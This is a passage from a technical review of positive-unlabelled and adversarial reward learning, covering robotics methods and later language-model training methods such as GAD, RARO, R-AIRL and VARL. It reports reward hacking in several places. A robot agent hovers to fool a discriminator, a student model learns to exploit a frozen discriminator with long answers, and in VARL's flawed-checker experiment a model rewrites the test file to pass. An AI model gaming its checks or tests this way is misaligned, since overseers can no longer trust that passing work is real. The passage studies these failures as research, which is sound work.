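In image generation, Guo and colleagues prove that the discriminator D outputs the assumed prior for every image once the generated images match the real ones. If the prior is 0.7 at that point, the loss still treats 30% of the generated images as poor, although they are indistinguishable from real ones.

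### When η is too high

If η = 0.5 but only 20% of the agent's samples are successes, the loss subtracts more than those successes contribute. The −log(1 − D) terms for images of success have a combined weight of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the unclamped loss keeps falling as the score of these images approaches 1. Raising that score from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers the loss by about 1.4, which more than offsets the increase of about 1.3 from scoring every failure at 0.8 instead of 0.

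When η is too high, an ideal discriminator can still give failures a score of zero, because it sets each image's score separately. A real network often cannot raise one image's score without raising the scores of similar images, so the loss can reward it for scoring failures as successes.

The clamp stops the loss from falling without limit, but it produces optimism of its own. If η is too high, ordinary steps push r = R0(agent) − η·R0(demonstrations) below zero and corrective steps push it back, so it should stay close to zero. R0 is the average of −log(1 − D), which is also PURL's reward, so r = 0 means that

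average reward of agent samples = η × average reward of demonstrations

If successes earn as much as demonstrations would, failures have to supply the rest. On average, a failure then earns this fraction of the reward for a success:

(η − α) / (1 − α)

With η = 0.5, the fraction is 44% at α = 0.1, 29% at α = 0.3 and zero at α = 0.5. With η = 0.7, it is 67%, 57% and 40% at the same values of α.

Some of this reward could guide an unskilled agent if it goes to near misses. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that early false positives did this in AGILE. But the agent can also exploit the reward. Suppose that the agent succeeds in 10% of its samples, and that the discriminator mistakes hovering the gripper just above the object for success. With η = 0.5, hovering can make up 40% of the samples and earn as much as a success, provided that other failures earn nothing.

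If all the failures end in hovering, the reward for hovering falls to 44% of the reward for a success. This difference helps only if the agent succeeds often enough to learn from it. GAIL's ideal discriminator would give hovering no reward, since no demonstration ends that way.

### Which values worked best

Xu and Denil tested several values of η on the lifting task. After each policy converged, they measured its discriminator's average scores on held-out demonstrations and failures. The discriminator classified both sets as failures when η was low and as successes when η was high. At η = 0.5, it classified both correctly and the policy performed best.

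These results fit the formulas qualitatively. If a skilled agent's α is close to 1, an η of 0.25 gives even a demonstration a score of about 0.25. If η is 0.9 and α is 0.5, failures earn on average 80% as much as successes. The fit is only qualitative because the paper does not report α, which probably differed between runs since each policy learned from its own discriminator.

A value of 0.5 was also best on the lifting task when the discriminator was used to switch off an unreliable reward model. Treating all the agent's states as negatives made the predicted rewards too low, and using no discriminator made them too high.

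For nn-PUGAIL, Xu and Denil's search yielded η values of 0.25 for the walker, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. If η simply measured success, one would expect the reverse order. The walker agent came close to the expert, whereas the stacking agent never reached the best possible performance, so α was probably highest on the walker and lowest on stacking.

One explanation is that η hardly mattered on the walker, where every method did well. Another is that η also controls how strongly the clamp limits memorisation, and harder tasks with camera images need a stronger limit. Xu and Denil note that the best η depends on the number of demonstrations as well as the task. This supports the second explanation, because the number of demonstrations affects the risk of memorisation but not the success share of a given policy.

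Kiryo and colleagues found a similar effect on fixed datasets when they misstated the known class prior by up to 20% in either direction. On handwritten digits, the correct value was best, and underestimating it did more harm than overestimating it. On numerical features and news articles, the best value was 10% too high, and on photographs it was 20% too high. They suggest that a higher η biases the estimate but moves the method further from the unclamped version, which overfits.

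A slight overestimate therefore seems safer than an underestimate when the data are fixed. Other work on fixed recordings also suggests some tolerance for error in η. Yan and colleagues found that their results were not sensitive to η, and Żołna and colleagues got good results from ORIL with the same η on every task. But in these cases no policy was producing new samples that could exploit an overestimate. When an agent starts with almost no successes, η = 0.5 is also wrong by far more than 20%.

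### Choosing η without measuring success

Tuning η is difficult for the same reason as tuning AGILE's ρ. The lifting tests used labelled failures and the simulator's true reward, but PURL was meant to work without either. Measurements that need neither tend to favour extreme values of η.

We cannot choose η by minimising the PU loss. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, point out that setting the prior to zero and rejecting everything is a trivial solution. Accuracy on held-out demonstrations favours a high η, because a discriminator that accepts everything classifies them all correctly. The learned reward also favours a high η, because raising η gives reward to more failures.

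Choosing η by watching the finished policies would avoid these biases, but it can identify only the best constant value, which may still be wrong for most of the run.

### Comparing η with AGILE's discarded fraction

The fraction of samples that AGILE discards, 1 − ρ, is also a guess about α. Suppose that both methods make the same guess, so η = 1 − ρ, that all successes look alike, and that AGILE ranks them above every failure. The table then gives an ideal discriminator's score for a success.

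| Guess | AGILE, α = 0.8 | PURL, α = 0.8 | AGILE, α = 1 | PURL, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When the assumed success share is too low, AGILE leaves some successes among the negatives. It trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives, though, so a success never scores below one half in this simple case. PURL lowers the score of every success in proportion to the error. The two methods give successes the same score when the assumed share is 0.5, and PURL gives them a higher score when it is above 0.5.

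When the assumed success share is too high, AGILE discards some fraction of the failures, and PURL gives an average failure that same fraction of a success's reward. AGILE only stops lowering the scores of the failures it discards, whereas PURL's corrective steps raise the scores of agent samples, including failures.

However, AGILE can recover better than PURL once an exploit becomes common. In the hovering example, 10% of the samples are successes and the other 90% show hovering. With ρ = 0.5, all the samples that AGILE keeps as negatives show hovering, so hovering's score can fall to zero. PURL with η = 0.5 keeps giving hovering 44% of a success's reward until α rises.

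Bahdanau and colleagues got their best results with ρ = 25%, which amounts to assuming that 75% of samples are successes. This setting isn't directly comparable with PURL's best one, because AGILE's positive examples show only finished scenes, while PURL's include every image from a demonstration. The same agent would therefore have a different α under each method.

### Changing η during training

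The simplest remedy is a schedule that raises η as training goes on, which Xu and Denil suggest but did not try. Guo and colleagues tested the idea in image generation, using the PU loss to train a network to produce pictures of cats. They compared four patterns:

- η rose smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7.
- η started at 0.3 and rose by 0.1 every 10,000 iterations until it reached 0.7.
- η stayed at 0.3.
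- η stayed at 0.5.

The stepped increase gave the worst average image quality. The smooth increase did better and was fairly stable later in training, but a constant 0.3 was more stable and about as good. A constant 0.5 did worst at the start and fluctuated widely, yet it produced the best images by the end. Guo and colleagues suggest that 0.5 was far above the share of good images at the start. All four patterns did better than a competing method without PU learning.

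This is weak evidence against schedules, since it covers one dataset and nobody measured the true share of good images. But it suggests that raising η too fast is risky. In reinforcement learning, a schedule for η has the same weakness as one for ρ, because it ignores the agent's progress. If the agent stalls while η keeps rising, the reward for failures rises too.

A running estimate of η could follow that progress, but it cannot be based on the discriminator's average score, because the update would return the same value of η it started with. An estimator has to use other information. For example, Garg and colleagues' method compares the shares of positive and unlabelled examples that score above a threshold.

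*Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2018) addresses prior shift, where the share of positives changes after training. It shows that if the new share is known, the shift is equivalent to changing the weight given to false positives relative to missed positives. For example, if α rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold for calling a sample a success should fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

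Mielniczuk and colleagues estimate the new prior by matching distributions, using kernels (measures of similarity) to compare samples. They don't need to predict labels for the new samples first. They prove the estimate converges to the true value and bound its error for a finite sample. Nakajima and Sugiyama warn that kernel methods for estimating priors are usually hard to apply to large, high-dimensional datasets. Datasets of camera images are a clear example.

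Nakajima and Sugiyama's own method does not need η during training. It learns the ratio w = p/q directly, for example by minimising

−E_demo[w] + ½ E_agent[w²]

Multiplying w by the class prior gives the probability of success. A clamp that requires only a lower bound on the prior is added to limit overfitting. This bound can be tuned on held-out positives and unlabelled data, because the unclamped loss contains neither the bound nor the prior.

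This looks like a good fit for reward learning, although they did not test it for that purpose. For a success that resembles the demonstrations, w equals 1/α, so it falls from 10 to 1 as α rises from 0.1 to 1. The reward would still shrink as the agent improved, but a wrong guess at η would not shrink it further.

Prior-shift methods also assume that only the proportions of positives and negatives change, not what each class looks like. But an agent's failures change during training, and may go from random movements to near misses, so a discriminator trained at one stage would have to learn about the new failures as well as adjust its threshold.

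### Adding some labelled failures

In the 2019 version of their paper, Xu and Denil also propose a loss for cases where someone has collected examples of definite failures:

R1(agent) + R0(agent) − η·R0(demonstrations) − (1 − η)·R1(failures)

The failures give the discriminator real negatives, but η still appears twice, so this does not remove the need to guess it.

Labelled failures can be used to estimate η instead. Suppose that the discriminator accepts 90% of held-out demonstrations, 10% of known failures and 66% of the agent's current samples. If the agent's successes and failures resemble those two sets, η must be

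(0.66 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.70

The discriminator can be inaccurate as long as it accepts demonstrations more often than failures. However, the old failures would not include a new exploit, so the formula would count the exploit as success and raise η at the wrong time.

Labelling a random sample of the agent's latest attempts avoids this. If a person finds 70 successes among 100 attempts, the true rate is probably between 60% and 80%. That is a usable estimate of η for a discriminator that scores whole episodes, but someone would have to repeat the check as the agent improved. The check is less direct for PURL, because the person judges whole episodes and PURL needs the share of single images that could have come from a demonstration.

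### Successes that look different from the demonstrations

Even with the correct η, some successes may still score low. In the earlier block example, the red block is on the right in 10% of the demonstrations. The agent's samples are 80% red on the right, 10% red on the left and 10% failures, so the true success share is 0.9. With η = 0.9 and no clamp, the ideal score for red on the right is 0.9 × 0.1/0.8, or 0.11, which matches GAIL's score to two decimal places.

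An estimated η could be even worse. An estimator that returns the largest class prior consistent with the data would give 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, because the agent rarely puts red on the left. This value would lower the score for red on the right to about 0.01.

The clamp might avoid this problem. With η = 0.9, r is zero if both kinds of success earn the same reward and failures earn nothing. The loss also favours a high score for red on the right, since some demonstrations show it. But r is also zero if failures earn as much as red on the left and red on the right earns 86% of that. The result depends on whether the network treats the two arrangements as more similar to each other than to failures.

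If no demonstration shows a success with red on the right, the unclamped score for such successes is zero for any η. They can then get a reward only because the network tends to generalise and the score is clamped, as probably happened in Xu and Denil's test with the changed blocks.

Yan and colleagues found a related pattern in fixed recordings. Their second discriminator, which trains on probable failures, worked better with an ordinary loss when the expert and the recorded agents had the same body, and with the PU loss when their bodies differed. They explain the second result by saying that the PU loss is more likely to accept expert-like behaviour in the recordings. Some optimism may therefore help when successes look unlike the demonstrations.

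*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) addresses the mismatch more directly by allowing the labelled positives to differ from the unlabelled ones. It needs two class priors, one for the training data and one for the test data, and treats both as known. One of its methods uses the ratio of the two negative shares, so errors in opposite directions compound. If both priors are really 0.5 but the user enters 0.6 for training and 0.4 for testing, the ratio becomes 1.5 instead of 1. The approach also relies on the negatives staying the same, but an agent's failures change.

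## The same problem in training language models

Successes that look unlike any demonstration are probably even more common in text than in robotics, because there are many ways to write a good answer. Since 2025, several research groups have nevertheless trained language models against discriminators and dealt with the model's own good answers in different ways.

### Why discriminators came back

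Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to language models in mathematics and programming, where software can check the final answer or run tests. Cai and colleagues point out that analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis have no such checker, although expert answers are plentiful. Collecting human comparisons of a model's answers is slow and expensive.

Language models usually learn from expert answers through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the expert's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is behavioural cloning applied to text, so errors compound once the model continues its own writing. A discriminator can score answers the model wrote itself, and it needs no data beyond the demonstrations.

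Chi and colleagues also used a discriminator because they wanted to train a small "student" model on the answers of a proprietary "teacher", a process called distillation. A discriminator needs only the text, whereas standard methods for training on the student's own answers need the teacher's token probabilities, which the owners of proprietary models often keep private.

The adversarial methods below all train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The standard version divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group. Like other ways of rescaling rewards, this can magnify errors when all the answers are equally good. Cai and colleagues removed the division because they found it introduced bias.

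### Ranking the student below the teacher

Chi and colleagues' method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains its discriminator on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The output r is a score without limits instead of a number between 0 and 1, and the loss on a pair is

−log σ(r(teacher's answer) − r(student's answer))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.05 when the teacher's answer is ahead by 3. The student's reward is the score of its own answer.

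The student's answer counts as the loser even when it equals or beats the teacher's, because nobody checks which is better. Comparing answers in pairs does not correct this. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal score is log(p/q) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where p and q are the answer's probabilities under the teacher and the student. An ideal GAIL discriminator contains the same ratio, so the reward still differs less between answers as the student comes to match the teacher.

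The pairwise loss helped in practice, though. Chi and colleagues tested both losses on a student with three billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. On prompts like those in training, fine-tuning scored 47.5, GAD with an ordinary cross-entropy loss, as in GAIL, scored 47.9, and GAD with the pairwise loss scored 48.9. On other prompts, the scores were 46.2, 46.4 and 47.9. Most of GAD's advantage over fine-tuning disappeared with the cross-entropy loss. The pairwise loss probably did better because its discriminator only has to rank two answers to the same prompt, rather than learn a standard that holds across easy and hard prompts.

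The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1, slightly above its teacher's 51.7. By the judge's standard, many of its answers must have been as good as the teacher answers that the discriminator ranked above them. Chi and colleagues still report that training was stable. When they froze the discriminator, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, but they found no sign of this when they kept training the discriminator.

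That supports retraining the reward model on the student's latest answers, but it is weaker evidence against slow degradation. Training lasted only about 2,400 steps, and for each experiment the researchers chose the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length, which can hide a decline late in training. The method also depended on a warm-up phase, in which the student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to rank them. A seven-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method, 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up, and 49.2 with fine-tuning.

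### Mixing in answers from earlier students

Ma and colleagues observed instability in this kind of training. When all the negatives came from the latest student, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance six times. They attribute this to the negatives changing after every update. For example, if the student switches from inventing facts to refusing to answer, the discriminator is no longer trained to reject invented facts and may score them highly if the student returns to them.

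Their remedy takes half of each discriminator batch from a pool of recent comparisons, while the student still trains only on its new answers. With the same amount of discriminator training, the number of dips below chance fell from six to one, and the trained students' results improved by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average.

The pool may also protect the reward for successes, although Ma and colleagues do not present it that way. Suppose that the teacher gives good answers 80% of the time and the student has just reached the same rate. If all the negatives are new answers, the ideal score is the same for good and bad answers. If half of the negatives instead come from a time when only 20% of the student's answers were good, then 50% of all the negatives are good answers. The ideal score is then higher for a good answer than for a bad one by log 4, or about 1.39.

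This difference would push the student past the teacher's rate of 80%, which is an error if the goal is to copy the teacher but an advantage if the goal is good answers. Ma and colleagues treat it as a bias. They prove that pooling makes the reward more accurate, but only by assuming that it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds. The pool keeps only recent comparisons, so the protection fades once the student stops improving.

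### A critic that can declare a tie

Cai and colleagues' method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic, which receives the policy's answer but not its reasoning, reasons about answers and tries to identify the expert's answer.

In the first design, the critic judged one answer at a time, and the policy received a reward of 1 if the verdict was "expert" and 0 otherwise. As the policy approached the expert, the critic had no reference answer for comparison, and against a perfect policy it could only guess. This is worse than a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything, which gives all answers the same reward. A guessing critic assigns 1s and 0s at random, and the policy trains on that noise.

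RARO therefore gives the critic the expert's answer and the policy's answer together, without marking which is which. The critic picks one or declares a tie. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, the rewards were as follows:

| Verdict | Critic earns | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| The policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

If the critic's better guess has probability c of being right, choosing an answer gives it an average reward of c. The critic should therefore declare a tie whenever c is below 0.55. For two equally good answers c is 0.5, so the critic gets a higher average reward from a tie than from a guess, and the policy gets a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. A reward below 0.5 for the critic would never make a tie the better choice, because the better of two guesses is right at least half the time.

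A tie can also mean that the problem is too hard for the critic. If the critic cannot solve the problem, it may be less than 55% sure even when the policy's answer is wrong, and the wrong answer then gets the same 0.6 as a correct one. This probably happened often. Ties settled at around 70% of verdicts after about 150 steps, but the finished policy solved only 41.3% of the test problems. Unless the policy found the training problems much easier than the test problems, many ties went to wrong answers.

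Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Version | DeepMath accuracy (%) | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 | Ties settle at about 70% of verdicts |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 | Not described |
| No ties | 38.6 | Not described |
| No pairwise comparison | 36.9 | The policy's reward varies much more |
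| No reasoning by the critic | 35.9 | The critic always declares a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 | Severe oscillation after about 300 steps, then only ties |

The test set has 635 problems, so each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, and the 2.7-point drop without ties could be partly due to chance. The drops without pairwise comparison and without the replay buffer are more convincing, and the training curves support both.

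The largest drop came from removing the buffer, which normally supplies half of the critic's comparisons. Without it, the policy apparently cycled through answers that exploited the critic's errors until the critic relearned to reject them. These exploits are not mislabelled successes, so mislabelling is only part of what makes this kind of training fragile. The buffer's older answers probably also include more failures, which would help the critic for the same reason that Ma and colleagues' pool does.

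A seven-billion-parameter model trained with RARO scored 57.5% on DeepMath, compared with 42.3% for fine-tuning and 66.2% for reinforcement learning with a true answer checker. RARO also worked on poetry, where no checker exists. GPT-5 judged its poems better than the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for fine-tuning.

Training on poetry was less stable, and the rewards of both the policy and the critic fluctuated. Cai and colleagues compare this to image discriminators that overfit to passing details, and add that some of the instability may reflect real ambiguity about which poem is better. The tie reward of 0.5 used for poetry may also have contributed, though they did not test this. At that value, declaring a tie never earned the critic more reward on average than guessing, so the critic gained by acting on even the slightest difference between two poems.

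### Relabelling answers that match the expert's

Fanconi and colleagues change the labels themselves. In their method, Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL), the positives are the expert's worked solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reach the same final answer. The negatives are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted. For school arithmetic, the errors are changed signs, altered numbers or a final answer swapped with an intermediate result. For multiple-choice questions, another language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to each wrong option.

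Oracle Filtering only removes successes from the negatives, whereas R-AIRL also adds them to the positives, which puts the policy's writing style in both classes. The corrupted solutions do the same for the expert's style, so a discriminator can no longer separate the classes by style alone.

The discriminator can score every token of a solution, every fifteenth token, or only the last token. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly on its first attempt. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects and MedReason contains medical questions.

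| Task and model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL, last token | R-AIRL, best setting | True answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
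| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings when Fanconi and colleagues chose the best scoring interval for each. It would also have won seven if they had scored only the last token, so the count does not depend on that choice. The gains on GSM8K are 14 to 16 points. The other four gains are at most 2.5 points and much less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly two points either side of each figure.

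Scoring every token was unreliable, and Qwen2.5-7B trained this way reached 38.4% on GSM8K. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of scoring errors that reach the policy. The labels may also contribute. A corrupted solution is identical to the original up to the inserted error, so the same opening tokens are labelled positive in one and negative in the other. Żołna and colleagues found a similar conflict in BabyAI when they trained GAIL on unfinished episodes.

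On these tasks, comparing the model's final answer with the expert's is largely the same as using an automatic checker. A checker for arithmetic or multiple-choice questions compares the model's answer with a stored correct one, and here the expert's answer serves as the stored one. Fanconi and colleagues call the comparison "verifier-free", but in their pseudocode they describe the training sets as based on "answer correctness". They also used correctness on validation questions to choose which version of each model to keep.

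If the expert's answers are reliable, it is simpler to reward the policy directly for matching them. The last column of the table approximates this method, and its values are higher than R-AIRL's in every row. However, R-AIRL's learned reward can also score solutions when no expert answer is available. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. But the labelling rule doesn't work for poems or essays, where a learned reward is most needed, because they have no final answer to compare with the expert's.

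The same paper comes closest to measuring the harm from mislabelled successes in language models. On GSM8K, a three-billion-parameter model reached 31% accuracy without answer matching and 56% with it. The correlation between the learned reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding corrupted solutions barely changed accuracy, but it made the reward better at picking the correct solution from several.

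Answer matching takes correct solutions out of the negatives and also adds solutions in the policy's style to the positives, so the 25-point gain reflects both changes. A third run that only deleted the correct solutions, as Oracle Filtering does, would have separated their effects.

### Correct answers as intended negatives

In Damani and colleagues' method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), a checker decides whether an answer is correct and the discriminator judges only whether it looks human. The reward is D for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

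Since the discriminator's score matters only for correct answers, it needs to train only on those. Every negative can then be a correct answer without being mislabelled, because the labels indicate whether a human or the model wrote the answer. If the model's correct answers become indistinguishable from human ones, the usual end point of adversarial training, D falls to one half, but a correct answer still gets a reward of 0.5 and a wrong one gets 0.

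The main experiment was bug fixing, using 22,000 faulty programs, each paired with a human fix. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%, and its edits were close in size to those of human programmers. Training on the checker alone gave similar accuracy but produced much larger rewrites.

A run with only the discriminator's reward produced small, human-looking edits but did not improve accuracy. Half of the model's fixes failed the tests at the start, so an ideal discriminator would have learned to treat failure as a sign that the model wrote the fix. The real one evidently did not learn to recognise working code well enough to help. The mislabelled correct fixes may have made this harder, but judging code without running it is hard even with perfect labels. Damani and colleagues similarly point out that the demonstrations directly show edit style but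 not correctness.

Another test of VARL used a flawed checker. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return its solution with the test file unchanged, but the checker ran whatever test file the model returned. The model could therefore pass by rewriting the test. Training on this checker, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, led to cheating in more than 96% of answers. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

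The discriminator could correct the cheating because it treated the model's answers as negatives even when they passed the checker. One in ten demonstrations also contained cheating. If half of the model's answers contain cheating, an ideal discriminator that uses only this feature scores a cheating answer at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. In the experiment, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back. Moving every passing answer into the positives, as R-AIRL does with matching answers, would have labelled the cheating as success.

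VARL is still vulnerable to spurious features. In a story-writing test, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories oscillated. Training became steadier when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone. Damani and colleagues list instability as a limitation of the method and say their engineering effort reduced it but did not eliminate it.

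### Positive-unlabelled methods for language models

None of the methods described so far uses the PU loss. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, adopt the idea that a student's answers are unlabelled, but they replace the loss with a ranking:

1. The teacher writes one answer to each prompt, which serves as the known positive.
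2. The student writes several answers of its own.
3. The student scores each of its answers with the teacher's answer in view, and also scores the teacher's answer.
4. Each student answer gets a weight proportional to σ(γr)·exp(r/τ), where r is its score minus the teacher's, and γ and τ are settings that control how sharply the weights favour the best answers.
5. The student trains to divide its probability among these answers in proportion to their weights.

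No answer gets a negative label, so two equally good answers get equal weight. The method also doesn't require an estimate of the class prior. But the weights always add up to 1, so two equally bad answers also get equal weight, and the method cannot distinguish a group of successes from a group of failures. It also relies on the student's judgement, which may contain the same mistakes as its answers.

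One baseline treats the student's answers as negatives. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Here the teacher's answer is always the preferred one. The table gives win rates (%) against GPT-4o on competition mathematics, as judged by another language model.

| Training after fine-tuning | Counting and probability | Geometry |
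|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| DPO, teacher always preferred | 46.2 | 45.7 |
| DPO, student's answers ranked against each other | 53.8 | 63.3 |
| Kou and colleagues' weights | 57.8 | 72.4 |

Always rejecting the student's answer made the model worse than no further training. Cai and colleagues had a similar result on number puzzles with three rounds of DPO that always preferred the expert's answer. Before DPO, the fine-tuned model solved 40.7% of the test puzzles, so perhaps 40% of the answers it was trained to reject in the first round were correct. Accuracy was 40.4% after the first round and 32.5% after the second. Both results fit the theory that mislabelled successes do harm, but neither experiment tested DPO after removing correct answers from the rejected set.

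*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies PU learning to a different source of data, users' behaviour with a chatbot's answers. Someone who copies an answer probably liked it, but someone who does not copy it may have liked it too. Copied answers are therefore positives and the rest are unlabelled.

They simulated this with datasets in which every answer already had a rating, so the true labels were known. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

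| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled answers as negatives | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| PU loss, unclamped | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| PU loss, non-negative | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Both standard PU losses beat the naive labels on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues also varied the share of liked answers that users copied. On UltraFeedback, their method's lead in R² over naive labels grew from about 0.10 when users copied 90% of the answers they liked to about 0.65 when they copied 10%, so naive labels did more harm when more successes were mislabelled.

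Their own method also corrects for selection bias, since people may copy a factual answer but rarely a friendly remark. It estimates the probability P that the user liked an answer and the probability T that the user would act on it. The probability that the user liked an answer without copying it is then

P(1 − T) / (1 − PT)

With P = 0.8, this is 0.78 if T is 0.1, so an uncopied remark counts mostly as a success. It is 0.29 if T is 0.9, so an uncopied factual answer counts mostly as a failure.

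How often people copy an answer reveals only the product PT. People copy an answer with P = 0.8 and T = 0.1 as often as one with P = 0.1 and T = 0.8, so the data alone cannot distinguish an answer that people like but seldom copy from one that they dislike. This is the class-prior problem again, for each answer separately. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but the proof doesn't show how to estimate them correctly.

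Better reward models also led to better policies. A chatbot trained to be safe scored 0.84 on one safety test with the naive reward model and 0.93 with the improved one. The reward model stayed fixed during this training, so the chatbot's improvement could not add successes to the reward model's negative examples.

### Which of these works measured the problem

| Work | Evidence about mislabelled successes |
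|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Known true labels and a controlled number of mislabelled successes, but no adversarial training |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Accuracy with and without answer matching, which also changes the positives |
| Cai and colleagues | Inferred from theory and from unstable training with a critic that judges single answers |
| Kou and colleagues | Assumed as a reason for avoiding negative labels |
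| Ma and colleagues | Indirect: discriminator accuracy, which they explain by forgotten failures |
| Chi and colleagues | Indirect: a student that matched its teacher without reported instability |
| Damani and colleagues | Not an error in VARL, and not isolated in the run with only a discriminator |

A direct measurement would be easy in several of these experiments. Cai and colleagues had a checker for their puzzles and mathematics problems, and Damani and colleagues had unit tests for every program. Either group could run these checks on the discriminator's negatives at each step, record the share that were correct, and compare that share with the reward that correct answers received.
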